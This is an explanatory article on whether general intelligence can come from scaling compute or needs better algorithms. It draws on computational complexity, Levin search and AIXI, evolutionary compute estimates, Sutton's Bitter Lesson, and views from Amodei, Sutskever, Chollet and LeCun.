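# Compute, algorithms and general intelligence: computational complexity and the limits of brute-force scaling

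## The question and the concepts it needs

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the resources, such as time and memory, needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether they can reach general intelligence by giving present learning methods more computing power, or only by finding better algorithms, and the answer depends partly on how those resources grow. General intelligence is roughly the ability to do or learn the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In recent years the argument has centred on large language models, which learn to predict text and which companies have improved partly by making them bigger.

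Some people think that compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, is enough or nearly enough to produce general intelligence. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei* (February 2026) that clever new techniques matter little compared with a short list of inputs, the first of which is compute. He gave a 90 percent chance that "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. Others think the field needs better algorithms. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two of them, Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, whose new companies have each raised over $1 billion to pursue other methods. A third view is that the compute some problems need grows so fast with their size that no realistic amount will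 solve them, and that building a general intelligence may be such a problem. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* presents a moderate version of this view, in which a language model with unlimited parameters, data and compute might master any given task, but learns so inefficiently that generality stays out of reach in practice.

### Three senses of "brute force"

Taken literally, brute force means trying every candidate until one works, such as every key to a cipher, every route through a list of cities, or every computer program of a given length. The method requires a way to recognise a solution but no insight into the problem. Its weakness is the number of candidates. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each additional bit doubles the work.

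In arguments about language models, "brute force" usually means scaling, which is spending more compute, data and parameters on a learning method that otherwise stays the same. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* uses the phrase this way when it argues that AI will need "efficiency and algorithmic cleverness, not just brute force". A training run makes a long series of small corrections to one model and leaves nearly all other possible models untried, so a proof that exhaustive search is infeasible does not apply to scaling without further argument.

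A looser sense has developed around *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods able to use growing amounts of compute outperform, in the long run, methods built on researchers' own knowledge of the subject. He singled out two such general methods, search and learning. His claim does not assume a fixed algorithm, and algorithms did change as compute grew. Speech recognition moved from hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract to statistical models, and then to deep learning. Go programs improved through search and through self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself.

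Most of the current dispute is about scaling, but people on both sides often switch between senses of "brute force". Sutton's essay uses the term once, in reporting the complaint of chess researchers whose knowledge-based programs had lost out to the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The literal sense fits badly even there, because the winning machine, IBM's Deep Blue, looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Yet Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, calls Sutton's preferred methods "brute force computation", and Transformer describes the lesson in much the same words. Other readers cite the essay as grounds for scaling language models, but Sutton doubts that use of it. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he called it "an interesting question" whether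 language models are a case of his lesson, since they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Amodei regards his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017, as basically the same as Sutton's. He told Patel that about seven things matter: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at very large scale, and two factors that concern numerical stability. Most people would count some of these as choices of algorithm. Amodei also says that developers have added a second phase of training, with a different objective, to text prediction. It is therefore unclear whether his claim is about scaling a fixed method or about general methods that improve as they grow, and refuting the first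 claim would not necessarily refute the second.

The line between compute and algorithms also blurs because some algorithmic improvements bring larger benefits when more compute is used. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model on each piece of input. In the paper's invented numbers, this design might save a factor of 1.1 in compute in a training run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25, compared with a model that uses all its parts every time. The larger gain depends on both the bigger budget and the better design, so how much of it to credit to each is partly a matter of convention.

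### How training works

The systems in dispute are mostly neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the network some data, computes a score called the loss, which is higher when the network's output is worse, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many times with more data.

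A language model's data are text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its task is to predict the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and about 6.9 when p is one in a thousand. Some of the average loss remains however long training continues, because text is not fully predictable. The part that more training can still remove is called the reducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its compute, data or parameters.

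Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate for training a language model is six FLOP per parameter per token, of which two run the network forwards and four work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Increasing both the parameters and the data tenfold multiplies the total by a hundred.

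How much a network learns from its data also depends on its inductive bias, meaning what the learning method assumes before it sees any data. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters across a picture, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A bias that suits the problem reduces the data and computation needed for learning, while a poorly suited one can make the right pattern very hard to find.

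In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In the next, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a person or program rewards good results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Early on, the rewards came mostly from people's judgements of answers. Increasingly, as Transformer describes, they come from automatic checks on tasks with clear correct answers, such as writing code or mathematical proofs. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, but the model can still use compute when it answers, called reasoning compute, to write out intermediate steps or make repeated attempts.

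### How cost grows with size

Adding up a list of n numbers takes about n steps. Comparing every number with every other takes about n²/2 steps, and examining every possible selection from the list takes 2^n. Computer scientists write these growth rates as O(n), O(n²) and O(2^n). A step count f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. It is polynomial if it is O(n^k) for some fixed k, and exponential if it grows like b^n for some fixed b greater than 1.

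The difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to solve larger problems by buying more compute. Suppose that each of four methods can just finish a problem of size 50 on today's budget:

| Growth of cost | Size within reach at 1,000 times the compute | Size within reach at 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| n (linear) | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| n² (quadratic) | about 1,580 | 50,000 |
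| n³ (cubic) | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2^n (exponential) | about 60 | about 70 |

If a method takes n^k steps on a problem of size n, multiplying the compute by some factor multiplies the largest size it can handle by the k-th root of that factor. With 1,000 times more compute, a linear method can handle a problem 1,000 times larger, and a cubic method one 10 times larger. If a method takes 2^n steps, each doubling of compute adds only one to n, so 1,000 times more compute adds about ten.

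More compute can also be used to solve more problems of the same size, and the number solved then rises in proportion to the compute, whatever the growth rate. Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports a roughly similar pattern when many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) work in parallel. Adding agents gets through many problems faster, but the benefit on harder problems often shrinks very quickly. His evidence is experimental, and he says there is less of it than he would like. It describes how well current systems divide up their work, which better coordination could change, whereas the rows of the table follow from arithmetic.

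O-notation omits constant factors and does not describe behavior at sizes below n₀. Either omission can reverse a judgment about what is practical. An exponential method that takes 2^n operations needs fewer operations than a polynomial method that takes 1,000,000 × n² for every problem up to size 29. A method that takes n^100 operations is also polynomial, but at size 10 it needs 10^100 operations, which no computer will ever perform. Because people and machines face problems of finite size, showing that a particular task is out of reach requires actual sizes and constants as well as a growth rate.

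### Hard problems, and what counts as solving them

For many practical problems, the only known algorithms that always work take exponential time. One example is finding 300 people in a social network who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. Finding one is much harder, because there are more than 10^263 ways to choose 300 people from even 1,000, and no known method avoids exponential time on every network.

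The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The general version of the friendship search is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, meaning that they have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved or disproved this since Stephen Cook posed the question in 1971, so any limit on AI that rests on NP-hardness depends on this belief being correct.

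It is also a limit on the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size. An algorithm may be slow on those inputs and fast on nearly all others. Average-case complexity is the expected amount of computation over inputs from a stated probability distribution, so it depends on the distribution chosen. A problem can be NP-hard and still easy on average for some natural distribution. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs, so they construct them carefully. Problems from nature or industry are often easier, and existing software solves some very large ones exactly.

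Often an approximate solution, within a stated margin of the best, is good enough, but some problems are hard even to approximate. For cities on a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can find a tour as close to the shortest as one likes, though they take longer as the margin shrinks. For the largest group of mutual friends, guaranteeing even a rough approximation is NP-hard. An argument from hardness to a limit on AI therefore works only if intelligence requires exact answers on the hardest inputs, which people do not seem to produce, or if the typical and approximate version of the task is also hard.

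### Two meanings of "algorithmic complexity"

Writers use "algorithmic complexity" in two senses. One, the sense used so far, is the resources an algorithm needs to run. The other is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, usually called Kolmogorov complexity. The first million digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print them. A million digits from rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

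A short program can take extremely long to run. A program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to its end would fit on a few pages, but it would not choose its first move within the lifetime of the universe. Kolmogorov complexity matters for general intelligence mainly when someone proposes to find an intelligent program by trying all programs in order of length. If the shortest one has n bits, the search may have to go through about 2^n candidates, so ten extra bits multiply that number by about a thousand. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, and nobody knows what n would be for an intelligent program.

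### General intelligence has no agreed test

Complexity theory starts from an exactly stated problem. No exact statement of general intelligence is widely accepted, and the definitions in use differ. In describing a country of geniuses, Amodei judges machines by whether they do the work of very able people. Sutton prefers a definition from the computer scientist John McCarthy, for whom intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". He told Patel that language models fall short of this standard because they have no goal. Patel replied that predicting the next token is a goal, but Sutton disagreed because the prediction does not change the world. He added that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. A model that proves difficult theorems has made a lot of progress by Amodei's standard,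 but perhaps not much by Sutton's.

This affects each kind of evidence in the dispute. A theorem about how hard learning is applies to the formal problem its author substituted for intelligence. Scaling laws predict loss, and a benchmark score covers the tasks in the benchmark. Connecting any of these results to general intelligence takes a separate argument, which is usually less exact than the result itself. Opinion surveys have the same difficulty. The Decoder's article *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The association published that figure in March 2025, well before the current models. Even then, someone using Sutton's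 definition and someone using Amodei's could have given opposite answers while expecting the same machines.

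## The case that enough compute is sufficient

If compute were free and unlimited, nobody would need to discover clever algorithms one at a time. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a short procedure that finds them by trying every possible program. This brute-force search largely settles what unlimited compute could do, but not whether an affordable amount would be enough. To argue that it would, supporters of scaling appeal to evolution, the history of AI and comparisons with animal brains.

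### Searching every program

Levin's procedure works on problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 is an example, since one multiplication is enough to test a proposed pair. The search goes in rounds:

1. Set a budget of t steps, starting with t = 2.
2. Take every program whose length l, in bits, is at most log₂ t, and run it for t × 2^−l steps.
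3. Check whatever each program outputs, and stop if one of the outputs solves the problem.
4. Otherwise double t and return to step 2.

A program's share of the time halves with each bit added to its length, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time. There are more long programs than short ones, so the shares could add up to more than 1. To prevent this, the search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The shares then add up to at most 1, so a round takes at most t steps.

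Suppose that a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,024 steps, including the check. In the round with a budget of 2^19 steps, it gets only 512 steps and fails. In the next round it gets 1,024 and succeeds. All the rounds together take about 2.1 million steps, roughly 2,000 times what the program needs alone. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the general bound as 2^(l+1) times the running time of the best program, where l is that program's length. If a program needs slightly more steps than a round allows, it can't finish until the next round, which can add another factor of two.

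These factors are small compared with 2^l. For a 100-bit program, which holds about as much information as twelve characters of ordinary text, 2^l is roughly 1.3 × 10^30. If such a program could solve a problem in one second, Levin's search might need about three trillion times the age of the universe to find it on the same machine.

Levin's search is slower than the fastest program for a problem by a factor that depends on the program's length and stays the same as the problem grows. If a polynomial-time algorithm exists for an NP-hard puzzle with checkable answers, Levin's search already solves that puzzle in polynomial time, even though nobody knows the algorithm. In O-notation, the search is therefore as good as the best possible method. Hutter (2002) warns in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that this can be misleading, because a constant factor of 10^42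 also counts as O(1).

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter reduced the factor from 2^l to 5. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem and searches through mathematical proofs for one showing that a program meets the specification within a stated time. Meanwhile, it spends 80 percent of its computing time running the fastest program it has found so far. In exchange, the search adds a one-off delay that at least doubles with each additional bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the delay would exceed 10^300 steps.

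### From puzzles to an agent

Most of what people do with their intelligence can't be checked quickly. Someone choosing a career or running a company finds out only gradually, if at all, whether they chose well. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, addresses this kind of problem. It receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this calculation exactly, so Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* constructs a limited version, AIXItl, which is measured only against programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision.

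Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward. AIXItl chooses between programs by their estimates, so it has to exclude any that overestimate. Before it first acts, it generates every bit string up to a set length and keeps those that are valid proofs that a particular program never overestimates its reward. Then, at each decision, it runs the programs with such proofs, stops any that exceed t steps, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It observes the result before making the next decision.

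There can be about 2^l programs, each running for t steps, so a decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. The preparation takes far more, because the proofs are usually much longer than the programs they concern. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, judged by the estimates that can be justified. The guarantee does not cover a program that acts brilliantly but whose estimates cannot be justified. Hutter lists this as a limitation, though he doubts that good decisions are ever entirely without some way of justifying them. So even if a program equivalent to a human mind fits within the limits, the theorem does not quite establish that AIXItl would match it.

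Nobody knows how large l would have to be. The human genome offers a crude comparison, since it guides the growth of a brain that can learn. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts the genome's size at about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. If l were 6 billion, 2^l would have 1.8 billion digits. Even if only a thousandth of the genome mattered for intelligence, 2^l would have 1.8 million digits. A genome is not a computer program, and much shorter intelligent programs may exist, but l would have to be tiny for anyone to be able to run the search.

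Ray Solomonoff, who developed much of the theory behind these methods, suggested a remedy in 1985. As Chedid describes it, the machine should store its solutions to earlier problems so that new programs can reuse them through short references. If this shortened the required program from 100 bits to 40, the factor would fall from about 10^30 to about 10^12. Such a machine would learn from experience, and its speed would depend on how useful its stored solutions were.

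A simple general algorithm can therefore solve any problem that some program can solve, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation it needs. That makes it hard to argue that machine intelligence needs some ingredient beyond computation, unless one also denies that any program could be intelligent, as a few philosophers do. But the algorithm is of no use to a company limited to 10^27 operations. A method that runs within a realistic limit can examine only a small fraction of the possible programs, so its success depends on how well it chooses them.

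### Evolution as an existence proof

Natural selection produced intelligence without any theory of how intelligence works guiding it. It kept variants that worked slightly better and built on them, rather than trying genomes in order of length, which makes it much closer to neural network training than Levin's search is. If such an undirected process could produce intelligence, then using as much computation as evolution did might be enough to produce it too.

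Cotra estimated how much computation nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history as part of her work on the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, one that could raise world economic growth roughly tenfold. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her calculation. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Multiplying the three figures gives 10^41 FLOP.

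Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, put the largest one it could estimate at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025. Evolution's total is 200 trillion times larger. Even if the largest run grew fourfold every year, it would take about 24 years to catch up. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast, and her other starting points led to much lower figures:

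| Starting point | Cotra's median estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of a run of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 10^28 | 20 |
| A network with roughly the brain's computing power, trained on tasks lasting minutes or less | 10^31 | 20,000 |
| A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million |
| A network with roughly the brain's computing power, trained on tasks lasting hours | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million |
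| The same kind of network, trained on tasks lasting about a year | 10^38 | 200 billion |
| Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 200 trillion |

All of these estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, and better ones would lower them. The range of thirteen orders of magnitude also reflects different guesses about how efficiently a machine can learn. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs only about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. She raised the figure by about three orders of magnitude, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person. She then raised it again because companies could already afford runs near that size and had not produced a transformative model.

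#### How far to trust the evolutionary count

Several people have questioned the figure of 10^41. Sempere points out that it includes the computation in the animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A rerun of evolution would need both, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. He does not know how detailed the environment would need to be. A world like the video game Minecraft's would add almost nothing to the total, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere might add many orders of magnitude.

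Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* converts calories consumed, or energy used by brains, into computation to get upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP for evolution. These are a little below Cotra's figure, but the difference is trivial compared with the gap between evolution's computation and that of present training runs.

A deeper objection is that evolution may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely that happens. Suppose that evolution produces intelligence on one suitable planet in a billion. That planet's inhabitants might conclude that 10^41 FLOP is enough, because their own evolution took that much. A fair count would include the planets where the same search failed, which brings the expected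 computation per success to about 10^50 FLOP.

Evidence from other animals limits how much luck the evolution of intelligence could have required. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent after their lineages split from a simple common ancestor, so evolving that much intelligence seems relatively easy. Shulman's slides outline the possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be easy to evolve as well, or the remaining step from crows or chimpanzees to humans may be the hard one. The common ancestor may also have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. In that case the luck came earlier, and comparing the ancestor's descendants would not reveal it.

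This objection applies less to the figure for a single lifetime, because human brains reliably learn on something like 10^24 FLOP, however much luck went into the genome they grow from. But they start with learning machinery that evolution had already found, and engineers would have to find an equivalent. Evolution may also have used more compute than necessary, because it selected for survival and reproduction, and intelligence was only sometimes useful for those. Engineers can train a system directly on intellectual tasks and can start from text that intelligent people have already written.

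### The practical argument

#### Sutton's lesson

People who expect scaling to work in practice rely on methods that improve one candidate step by step, rather than on trying every program or rerunning evolution. They point to a record of such methods overtaking more ingenious ones. *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's essay, is the best-known account of that record and gives a reason for it. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, compute becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use the extra compute come to outperform those that can't. Researchers tend instead to treat their computing power as fixed, which would make building in their own knowledge of the subject one of the few ways to improve a program.

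His four cases follow this pattern. Go followed the same course as chess about 20 years later, after researchers had made enormous efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical systems that did much more computation than their rivals won an early contest in the 1970s, sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with deep neural networks.

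The vision case also shows a limit of the lesson. By Sutton's own account, modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, which are assumptions their designers built in. He wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", by which he means general ways of searching and learning. Those methods are algorithms that people had to invent. His essay is a guide to which algorithms to prefer as compute grows, and it doesn't name an amount of compute that would produce general intelligence. His later doubts about language models are consistent with that preference.

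The essay is limited as evidence for scaling because Sutton chose the four fields himself and did not count cases where a general method used a lot of compute and made little progress. Success in those fields was also fairly easy to measure, by a won game, a correct transcript or the right label on a picture, so the pattern may not hold for work where nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good.

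#### The scaling hypothesis and the "big blob"

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made a more specific prediction in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, training bigger networks on more data will produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. No one would have to design each ability, because the network would acquire them as ways of lowering its loss.

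Given the text "The train left at 14:50 and took 95 minutes, so it arrived at", a small model may predict only that a time of day comes next and spread its probability over hundreds of times. A model that can add will put nearly all its probability on 16:25, so its loss on that sentence will be much lower. Early in training, learning spelling and grammar greatly reduces the loss. After that, more of the remaining reduction comes from learning facts, doing arithmetic and inferring the intentions of the people in the text.

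The example shows that better reasoning would lower the loss, but not that training will find that reasoning. Text contains so many regularities that a network could keep lowering its loss for a long time by memorising more of them. Branwen argued, largely on empirical grounds, that training finds reasoning as well. GPT-3 had a broadly similar design to GPT-2 but was over a hundred times larger, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not.

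Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis is broader because his list of inputs also includes the data and the training objective. He told Patel that he still holds it, and he now applies it to reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. The hypothesis is compatible with a lot of engineering, and even with a new objective, as long as performance on that objective also improves steadily with compute.

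#### Capability in proportion to training compute

Neither Branwen nor Amodei derives from his hypothesis the amount of compute that general intelligence requires. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI forecasting, offered a figure in 2022. In his model, the capability of a brain or a neural network is proportional to its net training compute, P = C × T, where C is the number of operations per cycle and T is the number of training cycles. For an animal, T covers the time it takes to mature. His estimates for a selection of brains and AI systems are rough, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten for the brains:

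| Brain or system | Net training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

The animals rank in a plausible order, and Cannell thinks the AI systems fit among them. He argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that is larger and trained for longer, because the human lineage had too little time to evolve a new architecture. Language then let each generation learn what earlier ones had discovered. On this account, human abilities come from scale and culture, and a large enough network trained on human writing could acquire similar ones.

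The ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because brain size, lifespan and intelligence tend to rise together across animals, so many other formulas would produce a similar ranking. Some animals also need extra explanation. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human, and Cannell attributes its lesser abilities to its faster maturation and the ocean's poorer opportunities for learning and tool use. Both explanations are reasonable, but they depend on the quality of the training as well as the quantity of compute.

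The computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum are an even clearer exception on his own list. He estimates that they performed the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 operations between 2018 and 2022, or 5,000 times his figure for a human. They spent those operations guessing inputs to a scrambling function until one gave an acceptable output, which made them no more intelligent. Cannell limits his formula to architectures and learning algorithms that are flexible and efficient enough, which rightly excludes Ethereum. This condition matters to the dispute because people who call for better algorithms doubt that present methods meet it. Cannell thought that some new algorithms might be necessary, but he expected them to arrive without much delay because ideas are easy to come by and the compute to test them is expensive.

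### What would count against it

By early 2026, holders of this view had made testable predictions. Amodei gave a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses" by early 2036. Cannell used a model to predict that AI would match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and humans between 2026 and 2032, and he gave a 75 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032. The training run that Epoch estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP had already used 50 times his figure for a human brain.

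That excess does not refute Cannell, who treats compute as a limit on what is possible and allows for some delay while researchers learn to use it. But he also says that projects with several orders of magnitude more compute than the brain are unlikely to be limited by it. If many teams could afford runs of 10^28 FLOP and none had built a system with human generality by the early 2030s, that would be strong evidence against his model. The scaling hypothesis would be undermined if loss kept falling for a long time while models gained no new abilities, or gained them only on tasks close to their training data.

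Amodei's version is harder to test because it involves more factors. If a large increase in compute brought little improvement, a defender could blame the data or the objective. A fair test would increase all the inputs on his list together and then measure the model's performance outside the areas it was trained in. Little improvement there would be strong evidence against his view. Another jump in programming or mathematics alone would be weak evidence for or against it.

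A method that reached general intelligence with much less compute would not count against the claim that compute is sufficient, since a wasteful method can be sufficient too. It would, however, weaken the practical case for spending ever more on present methods. A field in which methods built on human knowledge kept their lead as compute grew would count against Sutton's lesson. He reports that such methods help at first, so a lead of a few years would not be enough.

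## The case that better algorithms are needed

Few critics of scaling deny that larger models get better. Some think current methods use data and compute too inefficiently to reach general intelligence at an affordable price. Others think the methods lack something intelligence needs. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* illustrates the first concern with an imaginary industry that uses insertion sort, which puts each item in its place among those already sorted. Sceptics keep predicting that the method will never sort lists of a certain length, and companies keep proving them wrong by spending more. Insertion sort works on a list of any length, but it takes about n² steps for n items, while better methods take about n log n. For a billion items, that is about 10^18 steps compared with roughly 3 × 10^10.

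Critics of brute-force scaling cite how people learn as their main evidence that a much better method exists. They rely on indirect evidence because nobody can look up a better algorithm for intelligence and calculate the saving, as anyone can for sorting.

### Learning from little experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can give a system as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Playing chess well is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, who had to learn the game from nothing, but not in a program, whose developers may have supplied the knowledge.

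François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed to measure skill-acquisition efficiency instead. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is an average of such scores over a range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it takes in while practising. Generalisation difficulty is high when the practice reveals little about how to handle the test. Suppose that two systems with negligible priors reach the same standard in an unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours of similar practice and the other after 10,000. The faster learner scores about a thousand times higher. Chollet defines these quantities through the lengths of shortest programs, which no algorithm can compute in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for producing numbers.

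Chollet's formula does not include compute, and he discusses computational efficiency separately. A system that learned a game from one example after a year of calculation could still score very well. His definition therefore counts against scaling only to the extent that scaling gains skill from more data. Chollet presents it as one useful definition among several. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, expresses doubt that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. Amodei, who judges machines by the work they can do, has little reason to adopt it.

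Machines learn from far more experience than people do. A writer for Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on roads alone. A rough calculation also shows a large gap for language. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 15. A training run on 2 trillion tokens, or perhaps 1.5 trillion words, uses nearly 14,000 times as many.

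Counting words exaggerates the gap in some ways, because children also see and touch the things people talk about, and a language model learns about far more subjects than any child does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, nevertheless thinks the difference reveals a basic weakness. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

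Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. He suspects companies choose reinforcement learning tasks with published tests in mind. Together with weak generalisation, this could explain why a model that excels on hard tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

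#### Evolution as the child's pretraining

One reply is that children do not start from nothing, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps that corresponds to pretraining, in which case it would be fairer to compare a child with a pretrained model that picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

Sutskever accepts part of this. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having seen little of the world, and he thinks evolution may have supplied much of that ability. This weakens the comparison with Waymo. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning. Chollet adds that evolution can encode only a little information in the genome, and only about features of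 the world that stay the same for very long periods.

The argument from recent skills is suggestive but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities. Chollet lists small numbers and elementary geometry among the things people understand from birth. If evolution mainly supplied a way of learning, this supports the critics' case, because a compact and efficient way of learning is the kind of algorithm they want engineers to find. Supporters of scaling can answer that pretraining may produce such a method as a by-product of predicting text. Sutskever also mentions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from compute.

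Inefficient learning may also matter less for a machine than for a person, because a company can train a model once and then run millions of copies. One commenter on the sorting essay argued that people rarely solve truly new problems, so a system that handled nearly all the familiar ones could outperform them without being fully general. That seems right for work with plentiful examples, but the argument applies much less to a new scientific field or a company with unusual procedures, where the data for lengthy training do not exist.

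### Abilities that may be missing

#### Learning on the job

A new employee who is of little use in the first week may be very good after six months. A language model does not improve through work in the same way, because its parameters usually stay fixed after training. Sutskever regards continual learning as central to human ability. He points out that any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning what each job requires. He imagines a superintelligence that resembles an eager and very able 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

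Developers can partly achieve this without a new algorithm. A model can save notes and read them before its next task, and its developer can retrain it on records of its work. Notes suit facts and explicit procedures better than skills that are hard to put into words. AI researchers met that problem in the 1970s, when they turned doctors' explanations into hundreds of rules for diagnosing infections. As Transformer notes, the rules left out whatever the doctors could not express. Retraining avoids this problem but needs enough examples, so it still depends on how efficiently models learn.

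#### Predicting the world and planning in it

Yann LeCun objects mainly to what language models learn to predict. According to Fortune (2025), he told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI. He wants systems with a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

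His proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a video shows a glass sliding towards the edge of a table. A system that predicts the next frames pixel by pixel has to work out every reflection in the glass. A JEPA system compresses the video into a more abstract description and predicts only how that description will change. It can discard the reflections and keep the fact that the glass is about to fall. An agent can plan with such a model by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the action that brings it closest to its goal.

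A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version of this approach built at Meta, moved objects it had not encountered before on command. Transformer reports that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to abstract goals, such as entering a new market, which a planner has to break into steps, and those into smaller steps.

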